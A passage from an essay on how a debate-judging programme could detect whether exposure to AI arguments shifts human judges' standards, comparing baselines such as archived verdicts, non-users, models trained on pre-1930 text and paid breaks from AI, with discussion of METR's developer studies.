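In the first row, the rise from 50 to 58 is the shift outside the programme since 2026, and the rise from 58 to 61 is what judging added. Without the archive, the first two rows would look the same, with a gap of 3 between new and experienced judges. If only experienced judges re-judged the debates, the last row would appear to show no change.

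Chance could produce differences of this size. With one verdict per debate from each group, two groups with identical standards could differ by as much as 14 debates. Ten verdicts per debate would reduce that margin to about 4 points, small enough to detect the shift of 8. Detecting the shift of 3 would take about 25 verdicts per debate, or 2,500 from each group. Collecting 5,000 verdicts in 2029 would occupy the whole pool of 200 judges for five weeks. The organisers would also need 2,500 verdicts in 2026, and if they collected too few, they could not collect more later.

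The shift of 8 would not necessarily come from AI. A recession might make people more concerned about cost, or news of a failed flood wall elsewhere might change their minds. Debates about invented cities would reduce the influence of news, and organisers could adjust for differences in recruits' ages. Organisers also couldn't tell from the figures whether people had learned something or lost something.

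### Opinions from before exposure

The best baseline for a recruit would be her verdicts from before she had heard any AI arguments. It is too late to collect these from about half of American adults, and asking people to recall how they used to think is a poor alternative. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports that people consistently believe others were kinder and more honest in the past, although people's ratings of the morality of their own time have stayed about the same in surveys over the years.

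People's estimates of how AI has affected them may be unreliable too. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI made their work twice as valuable in March 2026 and, looking back, 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR's own staff reported the smallest changes of any group, perhaps because they knew that people's impressions had been wrong before.

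Surveys from before chatbots became common are more useful than memories. Organisers could compare recruits' attitudes with those of people who were their age in 2015. The comparison would cost little because the data already exist, and it could detect broad changes in what people value. But nobody judged these debates in 2015, and a survey without questions about flood walls cannot show how people would have weighed them.

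A programme can still collect verdicts from people who have not started using chatbots, some of whom will start later. It could have 1,000 non-users judge ten debates each now, repeat the exercise in two years, and compare those who had started using chatbots with those who had not. If the first group moved 8 points and the second 3, the 5-point difference would be the effect of starting to use chatbots, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed equally. At 11 minutes a debate, each round would take about 1,800 hours of judging.

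### People with little AI contact

A programme that cannot wait two years could compare users and non-users now. This would detect a difference in their standards, but the two groups also differ in age, income and education.

Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, used survey data to imitate a randomised trial. They found no link between using AI several times a week and later symptoms of depression. Debate organisers could likewise compare a 68-year-old chatbot user with a non-user of the same age and education. But they probably could not match the two on the reason one of them avoids chatbots. Someone who distrusts automated advice may also be more attached to old streets, regardless of how AI has affected other people.

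The comparison would also miss influence that spreads from person to person. If chatbot users adopt a standard and pass it on to friends who don't use chatbots, both groups change and the difference between them shrinks. Finding suitable people will also become more expensive. At the usage rates Pew reports, a programme would have to interview about 290 Americans under 30 to find 100 non-users. If usage rose to 90%, it would have to interview 1,000.

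### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers have trained language models on text from before a chosen date. Talkie was trained on English text published before 1930, and Yakura and colleagues used it in an experiment. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller model whose training text ends in 1913. If such a model could judge debates, it would have no exposure to AI arguments and its standards would never drift.

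Telling a modern model to pretend it is 1900 is easier but unreliable, because the model still draws on what it learned from later text. *TimeCapsule* (2026) compares the result to a costume drama, with an old style and modern assumptions.

Models trained on old text avoid that problem but have others. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could answer as a particular kind of writer might have between 1831 and 1930. When the models only had to rank possible answers, Talkie, which was trained on old text, filled in missing text correctly 39.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for a much larger modern model. But models trained on old text did far worse than commercial models when they had to write their own answers, and none of the models was fully convincing.

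Even a convincing model would reflect what people published, which is a biased sample of what they thought. Yakura and colleagues warn that such a model's answers do not establish what people of the period believed. Its standards would also come from the wrong period. A debate programme needs a baseline for how people today would judge without AI, and a model from 1930 differs from them by a century of other changes. Its training text would also lack the background needed to follow an argument about climate forecasts or modern flood insurance.

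Stopping at 2022 instead, just before ChatGPT's release, would solve much of that problem. But the model would still not be a person, and organisers would have to train it to judge without introducing later standards. They would also need human verdicts from before exposure to check its judgments, which they already lack.

A frozen model can still serve as a fixed reference point, even if it doesn't represent unexposed people. *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) evaluated an automated essay scorer as a way to keep test scores stable over time. If human judges increasingly disagreed with a frozen AI judge on new debates, either the people had changed or the new debates contained something the model misjudged. Having the human judges re-judge archived debates would help show which, because those arguments stay the same.

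### Paying people to avoid AI

An experiment can create a temporary group of non-users who resemble everyone else at the start. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from other devices. People who avoided AI for all 14 days received an $80 bonus.

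Compliance was fairly good. Of the 306 people assigned to the two-week group, 263 finished the main study, and 214 of those (70% of the 306) complied fully. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, and the difference remained two weeks after they could use AI again.

A debate programme could randomly assign half its recruits to avoid AI for two weeks before their first debate. If they judged differently from the others, recent AI use would be a likely cause. The experiment would miss any effect that outlasts the break. Suppose everyday use has moved recruits' judgements by 8 points, and only 3 fade within two weeks. The experiment would detect only a 3-point difference, because the other 5 points would remain in both groups.

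Stopping AI use also changes other parts of people's lives. Zhao and colleagues' participants saw more people during the two weeks, and some asked friends or coworkers questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot. If recruits became more sympathetic to the flood-prone district's residents, this might be because they had talked to more people.

Paying 200 recruits a year $80 each to give up AI for two weeks would cost a modest $16,000. Six months at the same weekly rate would cost $208,000, if people would accept that rate for so long. Many would refuse it even for two weeks. Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users Zhao and colleagues screened, only 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

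### How METR lost its control group

METR's research on software developers shows how refusals can undermine this kind of experiment. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced developers to use AI on each task, and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. It began a larger experiment that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. By February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues considered the new results unreliable, as they reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

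The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were the ones AI would have helped most. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Higher pay might therefore bring back some of the control group.

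A debate programme could lose the recruits it most needs to study. Suppose everyday AI use has shifted a quarter of recruits by 11 points and left the rest unchanged, and that the shift would disappear during a break from AI. If everyone in the affected quarter refuses to take the break, the experiment will find no shift.

METR considered several new designs. It could run shorter, better-paid experiments, or it could give everyone the same task so that people couldn't choose tasks that suit AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also deal with withheld tasks, but even more people might refuse.

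METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot with no AI-free group. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either the AI model Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This design measures how much more the newer model helps, but not how much either model helps compared with working alone. Debate organisers could give recruits older or newer chatbots in the same way, but the comparison would not reveal any shift that both chatbots caused.

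### What to record now

First verdicts are the most urgent thing to record, because each year's recruits may have had more exposure than the previous year's. A programme should choose a random set of debates and collect about 25 independent verdicts on each from people who have not judged before. Each judge should also give her reasons and confidence. The organisers should keep the full text of the debates, the instructions and the screen layout, and note whether judges could talk to one another.

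The organisers also need each judge's age, education and AI use, and permission to contact them again. If the same judges decide the same debates again in 2029, the organisers can tell whether those judges have changed or the programme is attracting different people. Young people who don't use AI are worth extra effort to recruit, since they are already a minority of their age group.

The archive should include debates written by people. If both AI debaters ignore residents' attachment in 2026, researchers can't use their debates to tell whether judges in 2029 have stopped caring about it. Organisers should keep the archive private and out of AI training data, or chatbots might repeat its arguments to future recruits. They should also save popular chatbots' current answers to the same questions, because companies withdraw old models. If people's standards later change, researchers could check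 whether they moved towards what the chatbots had argued.

An archive from 2026 won't contain arguments that debaters first invent in 2029. To cover newer arguments, organisers could add new debates every year, have the next year's recruits re-judge them, and add up the yearly shifts. But the errors would accumulate too. If each yearly comparison has a margin of error of about 3 points, the total over five years has a margin of about 6. The programme should therefore keep using some of the original debates for as long as judges can understand them.
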